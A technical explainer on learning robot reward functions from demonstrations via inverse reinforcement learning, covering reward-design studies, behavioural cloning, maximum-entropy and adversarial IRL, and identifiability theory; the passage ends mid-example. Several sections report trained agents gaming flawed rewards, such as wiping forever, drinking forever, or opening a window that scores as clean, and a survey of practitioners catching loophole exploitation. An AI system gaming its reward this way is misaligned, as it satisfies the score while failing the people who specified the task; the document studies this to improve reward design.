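# Learning robot reward functions from demonstrations, and whether they generalise

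## Why robots are given learned rewards

Reward learning methods specify a robot's task by example instead of by formula. One algorithm takes recordings of the task, usually of a person doing it or steering the robot through it, and fits a function that scores how well the task is going. A second algorithm then searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Researchers call the first step inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) when it infers a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list advanced helicopter manoeuvres and the prediction of taxi routes among its early uses.

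Learned rewards are appealing mainly because people can often demonstrate a task that they could not describe precisely. But demonstrations cover only a small part of the situations a robot will encounter, and a reward fitted to them is not guaranteed to be correct in the rest.

### The robot's decision problem

When a robot arm wipes a window, the arm and the glass are at each moment in some *state*, which includes the angles and speeds of the joints, where the cloth touches the pane, how hard it presses, and which patches are still dirty. The robot takes an *action*, such as moving the cloth slightly to the left, and a new state follows. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A greasy pane and a dry one have different dynamics because the same push moves the cloth a different distance on each. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to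 choose an action in each state, and a *reward function* assigns a number to states or actions. The states, actions, dynamics and reward function together form a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Training aims to maximise the *return*, which is the total reward with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100 instead of infinity. In reinforcement learning, the robot, or more often a simulation of it, tries actions, and the algorithm makes those that led to high returns more likely. If engineers already know the dynamics, they can use a planner to compute a policy without trial runs. Both methods are forms of *policy synthesis*.

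In *Learning a High-quality Robotic Wiping Policy Using Systematic Reward Analysis*, Liu, Kang and Ha (2025) trained a simulated arm to wipe tabletops of varying curvature and friction. Twenty times a second, the policy received 46 numbers, including joint positions, force readings and the next point to wipe, and returned six numbers that set the tool's position and tilt. It received no reading of the table's curvature or smoothness. Real robots also usually act on observations that include only part of the state.

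In this arrangement the reward serves as a specification. The engineer decides what counts as a clean window, and the learner or planner works out the arm movements. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) quote the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, which describes the reward as a way to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A reward that counts dirty patches doesn't depend on where the arm starts, how many joints it has or which room it is in. So in principle the engineer can reuse it for another robot or a taller window by running the learner or planner again, whereas a recording of joint movements would be useless after either change.

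### Writing the reward by hand

Somebody has to write the reward, though, and this turns out to be hard even for tasks that sound trivial.

The simplest reward for window wiping is 1 if the window ends up clean and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm moving at random will almost never clean a window, so nearly every attempt scores 0 and the algorithm gets little information about how to improve. Engineers therefore add rewards for things that tend to lead to success. robosuite, a simulator for robot arms, includes a table-wiping task with a sparse and a dense version of the reward. The sparse version gives a reward for each patch of dirt removed and another when none is left. The dense version adds up seven terms, which cover nearness to the dirt, contact with the table, each patch wiped and the finished table, along with penalties for collisions, excessive force and sudden acceleration. Someone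 has to choose a separate weight for most of these terms.

Liu and colleagues worked out how such a choice goes wrong. Their first reward gave points at every step for good wiping, plus a bonus for finishing. This allowed a "lazy" policy, which rushes to the bonus and wipes badly, and a "forever" policy, which wipes well but never finishes. Their starting weights were 29 points per step and 1,000 for finishing, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. Under these weights, a robot that wipes well and finishes after 25 steps collects roughly 1,450 points, while one that wipes well forever collects 2,900. As these totals suggest, four out of five training runs settled on a poor policy, which in half the cases was persistent wiping. The average success rate was 58%.

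Giving the wiping points once per region of the table instead of once per step raised success to 92% and stopped the endless wiping. The average error in wiping force also rose, from 267 to 333 on the study's measure, but the first figure excludes the episodes of endless wiping, which makes the original reward look better than it was. A language model that adjusted the weights during training then raised success to 98% and reduced the force error to 243. These results all come from simulations of a single chore.

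Liu and colleagues note that researchers typically tune these ratios through many rounds of trial and error. Booth and colleagues tested how well that works. They gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour each to train an agent in a toy world called Hungry Thirsty. The world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The goal is for it to be not hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. The whole reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

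The experts had four numbers to choose, and 53% of them submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and compared its success at keeping the agent fed against that of a policy optimised for the true goal. The failures therefore came from the rewards themselves, not from unlucky training.

For example, one participant gave the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, a reward of 1, and the worst, being both, −1. Hunger alone got 0.3 and thirst alone −0.35. These values look reasonable when each state is judged on its own, but the best policy under them is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on most steps, while walking to the food exposes it to the −1. Some 83% of the participants reasoned this way, judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned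 that rewards accumulate, although the algorithm maximises only the accumulated reward.

The second problem was what Booth and colleagues call overfitting, where a reward tuned until it works with one learning algorithm may work badly with another. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 had passed over another of their own rewards that did much better under some standard algorithm. In a separate computational test of 5,196 reward functions, their ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 had almost no relation to their ranking at 0.8 (rank correlation 0.07).

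The 53% comes from one toy domain in which each person had one hour, so it should not be read as the rate at which robotics laboratories get their rewards wrong. Laboratories have months, but their rewards have more than four numbers, and many real tasks lack an agreed measure of success like the one in Hungry Thirsty. The same researchers also surveyed 24 practitioners, 12 of whom had most recently designed a reward for a robotics task. Of the 24, 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error, and seven had caught the trained agent exploiting a loophole in it.

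In the study, 83% of the submitted rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. Many rewards were therefore right in one layout and wrong in another. Since hand-written rewards do not transfer automatically either, it would be unfair to expect learned ones to do so.

### Copying the demonstrator

Demonstrations can let designers avoid setting reward weights by hand. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gives driving as an example. A driver trades off many things at once and would struggle to state how much each matters relative to the others, but can demonstrate the trade-offs by driving.

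The simplest way to use such recordings is *behavioural cloning*, which needs no reward. It treats them as ordinary training data, with the situation as input and the demonstrator's action as the label, and fits a policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. It is easy to run and often works. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, attribute the rapid adoption of imitation learning in robotic manipulation to its success on long and complex tasks. Inferring a reward first and then running reinforcement learning on it takes more work, so anyone who proposes it needs to explain what it adds.

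The traditional explanation is *compounding errors*. If a cloned wiping policy lets the cloth drift two centimetres below the demonstrator's stroke, its next action is partly a guess, because no recording shows the cloth there. That guess may take the cloth further off. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in states that the demonstrator visits, then over T steps it has T chances of a first error. After that error it may err at every remaining step, and there can be nearly T of them. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε. For a 100-step wipe with an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

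DAgger reduces these mistakes by letting the learned policy act, having the expert label the states it reaches with the correct actions, and retraining with these examples added to the data. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the task length T, provided that an expert could recover quickly from a single wrong action. However, the expert must remain available throughout training.

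Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later proved that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth without an expert on call if it uses the logarithmic loss (the "as probable as possible" criterion above), the same parameters serve every time step, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. The quadratic growth can remain when the demonstrator's actions vary, as people's do. Robot actions are typically continuous quantities such as positions and forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with such actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in smooth and stable systems, when the learner is limited to simple policies.

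Measurements on manipulation tasks are less dramatic. Zeng and colleagues asked why cloned policies do better when they carry out several actions before looking at the scene again. Most researchers had attributed this to compounding errors. In a direct comparison on a simulated furniture-assembly task, compounding errors played a part, but the demonstrator's reliance on memory, which a policy that sees only the last frame or two cannot reproduce, had a much larger effect. The policies learned from 200 or more demonstrations, which probably helped.

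Compounding errors are real, but they are a weaker argument against cloning than they once were. The objection about coverage still holds. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a low imitation error does not guarantee that the robot will succeed in execution, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it encounters.

### The promise of transfer

The better argument for learning a reward is that it can still define the task when everything around the task changes. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), one of the founding papers of IRL, gives the classic statement of this argument. In a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes, it calls the reward, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

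Arora and Doshi, who credit the reasoning to Russell, argue that even a slight change in the dynamics, such as more noise in how actions turn out, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, and that there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward is unaffected, because what counts as a clean window does not depend on how slippery the glass is. If the new setting contains new states, an engineer needs to extend the reward to them, but might have to discard the policy.

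This argument is persuasive, but it applies to the right reward function, and IRL produces only an estimate. Ng and Russell themselves identify as a key issue that a large set of reward functions fits the same observed behaviour. Arora and Doshi point out that this set includes the function that gives zero everywhere. The difficulty lies in extending the estimate to new states, since a neural network scores them automatically, whether or not it has any basis for those scores.

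In the window example, a person might demonstrate the job twenty times, always on a closed window and always from the top left corner. An IRL method then fits a reward model to the recordings. (Maximum-entropy IRL, a standard choice, assumes that the demonstrator picks a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.) The recordings give the model good evidence about closed windows with a cloth on them. But during reinforcement learning, the arm makes many thousands of attempts and reaches states far from any in the demonstrations. In one of them, it catches the handle and the window swings open. An open window looks spotless in the camera image. If the reward model gives it the maximum reward, training will produce a robot that opens windows instead of cleaning them.

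An error of this kind is worse than an ordinary misprediction. A photo classifier that is wrong about one picture in a thousand does little harm if that picture seldom comes up. But training searches for a policy that scores highly, so it will steer the robot towards a state that the reward model overrates, however rare that state was at first. Goal-based rewards, which score a state by its closeness to the desired outcome, can have the same problem.

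*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a thought experiment in which a designer specifies a robot's rewards for different types of terrain, and the robot identifies the terrain with a learned classifier. The robot then encounters lava, which the designer had not included. The classifier's output is meaningless there, so the reward computed from it is arbitrary and the robot might drive into the lava. A reward learned from demonstrations has the same weakness and has usually been examined by fewer people.

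A learned reward is useful for transfer only if it accurately scores states that the demonstrations don't cover, because a policy will reach such states when it is given a new starting point, robot or room.

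## How inverse reinforcement learning computes a reward

Many reward functions fit the same recordings, so every IRL method needs a rule for choosing one and a way to apply that rule to a machine with continuous movements and unknown dynamics. The rules came first, and the methods that work on robots followed about a decade later.

### Matching the demonstrator's features

The early methods learn from *features* chosen by an engineer, not from raw camera images. Features are numbers describing aspects of a state that a demonstrator might care about, and the algorithm learns only how much weight to give each one. The driving simulator in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has 15 features. Five indicate the car's lane or whether it is off the road, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. The reward is a weighted sum, R(s) =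 w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features in state s and w is the list of weights.

A policy's *feature expectations*, μ, are the discounted sum of the features along a drive, averaged over many drives. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's expected return is w·μ. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return for every w. If their feature expectations differ by at most ε, their expected returns also differ by at most ε, as long as the weights have a total size of 1 or less. A learner can thus do as well as the demonstrator by matching the demonstrator's feature expectations, even if it never identifies the demonstrator's weights.

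The algorithm uses this fact in a loop. It begins with an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. It then runs reinforcement learning to get the best policy for those weights, measures its feature expectations, and adds the policy to the list. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a margin larger than ε. The number of rounds grows slightly faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states.

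Abbeel and Ng tested the loop on five driving styles, each demonstrated for two minutes. After 30 rounds, they picked a policy for each style by inspection, and all five policies reproduced the demonstrated style. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for a careful driver and +0.234 for one who aimed at other cars. A third driver kept to the middle lane and ignored traffic, yet the algorithm gave collisions a small positive weight of 0.009. The guarantee covers only behaviour, and Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward.

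In a second test, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the learner came close to the demonstrator's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions. The reward had one feature for each block of 256 cells, so a weight learned from a visit to one cell applied to the other 255. The reward generalised to unvisited states, but the engineer had decided in advance which states to treat as alike.

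The margin rule also excludes the all-zero reward mentioned earlier, along with any other constant reward in a task that never ends. Such a reward explains any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. The demonstrator's margin over other policies is therefore zero, so a search for the widest margin does not select it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* had used a similar heuristic four years earlier, preferring rewards that separate the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives.

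Margin-based methods work less well when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there may then be no single reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Feature matching is also ambiguous, because many mixtures of policies can produce the same feature expectations, and the earlier work offered no principle for choosing among them.

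### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues used a principle from statistics to choose among the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated features. They chose the one with the highest *entropy*, meaning the most evenly spread, because any other would build in preferences that the demonstrations do not support.

The formula takes a few lines to derive. Let p(ζ) be the probability of a path ζ, let f(ζ) be its feature totals, and let f̃ be the average totals in the demonstrations. The task is to maximise the entropy −Σ p(ζ) log p(ζ) under two constraints: the probabilities sum to 1, and Σ p(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, λ to the first and θ to the second, and sets the derivative with respect to each p(ζ) to zero:

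−log p(ζ) − 1 + λ + θ·f(ζ) = 0

Solving for p(ζ) gives

p(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all paths.

The multipliers θ act as reward weights, so θ·f(ζ) is the reward of the whole path. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The model allows for mistakes, but mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare. Allowing for mistakes matters when modelling people, who often deviate from the best course in complex tasks (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

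To fit the weights, the algorithm maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations:

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of f(ζ) under the model, so the gradient is the average of f(ζ) over the demonstrations minus the average under the model. If the demonstrators drove on fewer local roads than the model predicts, the weight on local roads goes down. At the maximum the two averages are equal, so the features match and the guarantee from feature matching still holds. A constant reward no longer fits all demonstrations, because it makes all paths of the same length equally likely, which is a poor prediction unless the demonstrator moves at random.

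This derivation assumes that the outcome of each action is certain. When it isn't, the entropy of a path includes randomness in the world as well as in the demonstrator's choices, and maximising it favours actions with unpredictable, possibly risky results. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the choice of action, given what the agent knows at the time. Later methods for robots mostly build on this version.

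### Eight detours out of ten

Suppose a robot has to cross a room. It can drive straight over a carpet or take a detour that is 1 metre longer, and in 8 of 10 demonstrations it takes the detour. The reward has two unknowns, a cost c for crossing the carpet and a cost d for each metre travelled. If the straight path is L metres long, its reward is −c − dL, and the detour's is −d(L + 1). Under the maximum-entropy model, the detour is exp(c − d) times as likely as the carpet. The demonstrations give a ratio of 8 to 2, so

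c − d = ln 4 = 1.386.

From these ten recordings, the model can learn only the difference between the carpet penalty and the penalty per metre, which is 1.386. The carpet penalty could be 1.486 with a penalty of 0.1 per metre, or 2.386 with a penalty of 1 per metre. Both rewards predict 8 detours in 10, so the recordings are equally likely under either.

The two rewards lead to different behaviour when someone moves the furniture and the detour becomes 5 metres longer than the direct path. The first reward subtracts 0.5 for the extra distance, less than the 1.486 it subtracts for crossing the carpet, so the robot still goes round. The second subtracts 5 for the distance and only 2.386 for the carpet, so the robot drives over the carpet. If the demonstrator wanted to keep dirty wheels off the carpet, the second reward produces the wrong behaviour even though it fits the data perfectly.

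The usual fitting procedure doesn't pick a sensible pair of costs either. With both costs at zero, half the model's paths cross the carpet, but only a fifth of the demonstrations do, so the gradient on the carpet's reward weight is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The demonstrations average 0.8 extra metres and the model's paths average 0.5, so the gradient on the distance weight is +0.3. The two weights move by equal amounts in opposite directions and stop at a carpet cost of 0.693 and a cost per metre of −0.693, which rewards the robot for driving further.

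An engineer could rule that out by requiring distance to have a positive cost. Demonstrations with a second detour of a different length would supply the missing equation, but more demonstrations of the same choice wouldn't. If all ten had taken the detour, there would be no finite solution without a penalty on large weights, because the likelihood keeps rising as c − d grows. It is easy to see what is missing with two features, but not with a neural network that has thousands of parameters.

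### The sum over all paths

Z(θ) has only two terms in the carpet example. In general it has one for every path the robot could take, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. With four actions to choose from at each of 100 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ paths.

Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every path by working backwards from the end of the task. For each state, their algorithm computes the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways to continue, using the sums it has already computed for the next states. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state, which is needed to compute the gradient. The amount of computation grows with the number of states and steps instead of the number of paths.

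This was fast enough to use on the roads around Pittsburgh, which the researchers modelled as more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, with 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. Their data were 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 75.3% for a margin-based method and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The improvement is modest, and the test covered only new trips by the same drivers on the same roads.

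A robot arm is much harder, because seven joints have seven angles and seven speeds. Dividing each of these 14 numbers into only ten steps, far too coarse for inserting a plug, already gives 10¹⁴ states, about 300 million times as many as the Pittsburgh road network. Arora and Doshi describe this exponential growth as a basic obstacle for IRL in robotics. The backward pass also requires a model of the dynamics, and nobody has an exact model of how a cloth drags on glass or how almonds roll out of a cup.

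### Sampling from the current policy

If a sum has too many terms, one can estimate it from a sample. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, do this with attempts by the robot itself. If a policy produces a path τ with probability q(τ), then

Z ≈ the average of exp(R(τ)) / q(τ) over the sampled paths.

The division corrects for uneven sampling. If the policy takes the detour nine times as often as the carpet, each detour in the sample counts for a ninth as much. Any policy that could produce every path gives the right answer on average. With only a few dozen samples, though, the estimate is useless if they miss the high-reward paths that make up most of the sum. Earlier methods sampled uniformly or close to the demonstrations, and on harder tasks extra samples generally didn't improve their results.

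The best sampling policy is one that takes each path with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)). That is also the policy that entropy-regularised reinforcement learning would compute from the current reward, so the two jobs can share their data. Guided cost learning repeats four steps:

1. The robot makes a few attempts with its current policy.
2. The algorithm adds them to a pool of all attempts so far.
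3. It adjusts the reward, now a neural network, to raise the score of the demonstrations relative to the pool.
4. It improves the policy a little under the new reward and returns to step 1.

This loop gives some protection against the window-opening robot of the previous section. If the network assigns too high a reward to an open window, the policy will start to open windows, those attempts will enter the pool, and the next update will lower their reward because the demonstrator never opened one. The loop can correct only the errors that the policy runs into during training, so it can't correct those that first appear when someone later uses the reward in another room.

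Finn and colleagues also had to add the demonstrations to the pool when sampling in small batches. Otherwise the objective often became unbounded, because the network could keep raising the reward of the demonstrations without changing its estimate of Z. They penalised rewards that fluctuate sharply along a path and rewards that fail to rise steadily during a demonstration. These penalties are assumptions about what rewards look like, and help to choose among functions that fit the data equally well.

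The team tested two tasks on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations per task that people gave by moving the robot's arm. After 90 sampled attempts, the robot placed a plate in a dish rack in every trial, while an earlier sampling method, relative entropy IRL, never succeeded. A network trained on the plate task also worked for new positions in the rack. The second task was to pour almonds into a cup, which was tested in two positions. The robot succeeded 84.7% of the time when it learned the reward and the policy together for each position, but 34% of the time when the researchers trained a new policy from the finished reward.

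Two cup positions are a small sample, but the gap is large, and it counts against the idea that the reward is the part worth keeping. The researchers explain that the demonstrations cover only a small part of the variation in the task, so the learned reward holds only locally. They suggest that, for hard tasks, one can keep the policy and discard the reward.

### A classifier with a reward inside

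Estimates based on whole paths are noisy, because a single path contains hundreds of actions and gets only one weight. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with single steps instead. They train a *discriminator*, a classifier that receives a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator and not from the robot. Its form is

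D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the known probability that the robot's policy takes action a in state s, and f is a neural network. Training alternates between the two sides. The discriminator learns to tell the robot from the demonstrator, then the policy learns to fool it, with log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. Substituting the formula for D turns this into f(s, a) − log π(a|s), which is the learned reward plus a bonus for varied actions. The alternation therefore solves the maximum-entropy problem without ever computing Z.

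In the carpet example, the demonstrator takes the detour with probability 0.8, and an untrained policy takes it with probability 0.5. The best discriminator gives a detour a 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 62% chance of being the demonstrator's, and a carpet crossing 29%. The policy's reward is then ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for the detour and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for the carpet, so it shifts towards the detour. When its probability of taking the detour reaches 0.8, the discriminator outputs one half for everything and the policy stops changing. An ordinary classifier would now contain nothing useful, a point Fu and colleagues make about generative adversarial imitation learning, a similar method that produces only a policy. In their version, f remains inside the discriminator, with values of ln 0.8 for the detour and ln 0.2 for the carpet, which again differ by 1.386.

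This f has a flaw as a reward, however. It records how strongly the demonstrator preferred each action in the training room. It would favour the detour by 1.386 at the fork however long the detour became, since the length never enters into it. Fu and colleagues call such a reward *entangled* with the dynamics, and they try to separate the two by splitting f:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state, g is the reward the engineer will keep, and h is a *shaping term* the engineer will discard. The last two terms are a form of potential shaping, which changes the reward without changing the optimal policies. When they are summed with discounting over an endless task, every h cancels except −h of the starting state, which no action can affect. So h can account for what lies ahead of each state, and g, which depends only on the current state, can represent what that state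 itself is worth. Under certain conditions, including predictable dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state, g equals the true reward up to a constant.

The ten carpet demonstrations do not meet those conditions. Any carpet cost and cost per metre that differ by 1.386 still yield a g and an h that reproduce the 8 detours. The split removes one source of ambiguity, but it can't make up for choices missing from the demonstrations.

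The step-by-step approach works for imitation. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, with 50 demonstrations, adversarial IRL scored 1,840, about the same as the demonstrator's 1,811, while a version that used whole paths scored −671. The reward in these tests could depend on actions. With a state-only reward, the kind meant for transfer, adversarial IRL scored 892.

### Two loops and what they cost

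All these methods run two nested loops, as *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes. The outer loop changes the reward, and the inner loop trains a policy on it. The inner loop is necessary because the only way to find out what behaviour a reward produces is to see how a policy behaves under it.

BC-IRL, by Szot and colleagues, keeps the loops but changes what the outer one optimises. Maximum-entropy methods raise the reward of demonstrated behaviour relative to everything else, which can leave the reward high only near the demonstrated states. BC-IRL instead adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it chooses the demonstrator's actions. This requires computing how a small change in the reward would alter the trained policy, which rules out some popular learning algorithms, such as SAC, that train the policy through estimates of future reward.

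Arora and Doshi find that solving the decision problem in the inner loop takes most of each iteration's time. The driving simulator needed 30 complete solutions to set the weights of 15 features. Guided cost learning and adversarial IRL reduce this computation by improving the policy slightly between reward updates instead of training it fully each time. Even so, *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) lists reinforcement learning in the inner loop as a significant computational burden of these methods.

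In simulation, this takes computer time. On a physical robot, it takes repeated attempts, and someone has to refill the cup or put the plate back each time. Early attempts also follow a reward that is still wrong. The PR2 needed 75 attempts to learn to pour into a cup in one position and 130 for the other, not counting any used to train a new policy from the finished reward. Hand-written rewards are no safer to run on a robot. When Finn and colleagues tried one for the dish rack, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate.

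Recent work tries to speed up inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates the reward and policy after each new observation of the demonstrator, without waiting for complete recordings. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) begins the robot's practice runs in states taken from the demonstrations, so the policy only has to search near those states instead of finding its way from the start each time. A simulator can set up these states instantly, but on a real robot someone would have to do it by hand, for example by preparing a half-poured cup of almonds before every attempt. Practising close to the demonstrations may also weaken the inner loop's protection against errors in the reward, because the policy has fewer chances to reach states that the reward overrates.

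## Theory: what demonstrations can establish about a reward

The ten carpet demonstrations did not determine the reward, and more recordings of the same choice would not have done so either. Theorists call this a problem of *identifiability*. A reward is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would rule out every other reward. If several rewards would remain, it is only *partially* identifiable, and the robot's behaviour then depends on how the remaining rewards differ.

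Some changes to a reward function don't affect the best policy in any environment, such as doubling every reward or adding a constant to every step of a task that never ends. Other changes have no effect on the best policy in the room where the demonstrator worked but alter it in a different room, so no amount of data from the first room will reveal them.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping, which adversarial IRL uses to split its reward network in two, is the best-known source of ambiguity. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward from R to

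R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The robot's reward increases by the discounted potential of the state it enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole path, these amounts cancel, except for the potential of the starting state.

Suppose a robot can either wipe a window at once with a dirty cloth, for a reward of 5, or first go to a bucket to rinse the cloth, for a reward of 0, and then wipe the window for a reward of 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bucket route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so it is better. Now let the bucket have a potential of 20 and every other state a potential of 0. The reward for going to the bucket rises to 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the reward for wiping afterwards falls to 6 − 20 = −14. The bucket route is still worth 18 + 0.9 × (−14) = 5.4, and the direct route is still worth 5. Someone who watches the robot rinse its cloth therefore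 cannot tell which of the two reward functions it is following.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that shaping in this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics. The shaping reward depends on where the robot actually ends up, but many reward models score only the state and the action. Such a model has to assign the 18 to setting off for the bucket, because in the demonstrations that action always led there.

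If someone later parks a trolley in front of the bucket, the robot sets off, bumps into the trolley, stays where it was and collects 18. It can repeat this at every step, so pushing against the trolley forever is worth 18/(1 − 0.9) = 180, compared with 5 for wiping the window. The true reward for pushing is zero, and the full formula would also have given zero, since the robot never reaches the bucket. Fu and colleagues describe this kind of reward as entangled with the dynamics.

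Even with the full formula, changing the discount factor can make the robot choose the worse option. If an engineer trains the robot with a discount factor of 0.99, the bucket route is worth 5.94 under the true reward. Under the shaped reward it is worth 18 − 0.99 × 14 = 4.14, which is less than 5, so the robot uses the dirty cloth. Nobody knows a human demonstrator's discount factor, so an engineer could easily train with a different one.

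### No guarantee under new dynamics

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what a method could infer if it knew the demonstrator's policy exactly, as it would with unlimited recordings. The answer depends on the *behavioural model*, the method's assumption about how a demonstrator's reward leads to actions. They analysed the three most common models. An *optimal* demonstrator always takes a best action. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its long-term value, so it rarely takes actions with much lower value than the best. The third is the maximum causal entropy model, which underlies most of the robot methods described earlier.

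The results are reassuring as long as the learned reward is used under the same conditions as the demonstrations. If the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann or the entropy model, every reward that fits the demonstrator's policy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. If the demonstrator is optimal, the fitted reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward but may rank the others wrongly.

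The theory also covers new starting states. Skalse and Abate define an optimal policy as one that takes a best action in every state, so it remains optimal wherever the robot starts. This makes the result almost trivial, but it depends on knowing what the demonstrator would do in every state. Twenty recordings that all start in the top left corner of a window don't contain that information, so the result guarantees nothing about a robot that starts at the bottom right.

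The guarantee no longer holds when the dynamics change. If an action can have several outcomes, the demonstrator's choice depends only on the average reward over those outcomes. Raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another therefore doesn't change the behaviour if the average stays the same. The reward for an outcome that never occurs can be anything. Skalse and Abate call such changes *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state.

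If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in a new environment, the old average no longer determines the new one. Two different sets of probabilities that each add up to 1 cannot be multiples of each other, so some rewards will always produce the required average under the old probabilities and any chosen average under the new ones. A reward can therefore fit the training environment perfectly and still give the action any value in the new environment.

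Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. The action "right" moves it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three actions slip in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of the three rightward moves, −1 for each of the three leftward moves and 0 for moving straight up or down. A second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for the leftward moves. The action "right" earns an average of 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. The averages for the other actions also match, so the two rewards produce the same behaviour.

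On a dry floor, the robot moves only in straight lines. "Right" then earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, so a robot trained on the second goes left.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where rewards that rank policies in opposite orders are 1 apart. For all three behavioural models, the rewards that fit the demonstrations include some that are 1 apart in the new environment. This holds whenever the dynamics differ, even if only in one state and by an arbitrarily small amount. It also holds when the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions have no effect.

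The theorem is less worrying for small changes. Suppose an action slips 10% of the time during the demonstrations and 9% of the time later. To lower the action's average reward by 2 in the new setting without changing the old average, a reward model would have to add 180 for slipping and subtract 20 for not slipping. A network trained with a penalty on rewards that are large or change abruptly is unlikely to produce such values. The theorem shows that a terrible reward can fit the data, but it doesn't show that an algorithm will choose it. Large changes are more worrying, since rewards between −2 and 2 were enough to reverse the robot on the grid.

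### Two experts who fit the opposite reward

These results assume perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy. With a finite number of recordings, a method can at best find a reward under which the demonstrator looks nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can transfer poorly to environments with different dynamics.

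Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. The true reward is 1 at every step in state 1 and 0 at every step in state 0. As in maximum-entropy IRL, agents also earn a bonus for varied actions. Two experts pursue this reward in different environments:

- In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. Its actions have no effect, so it chooses at random.
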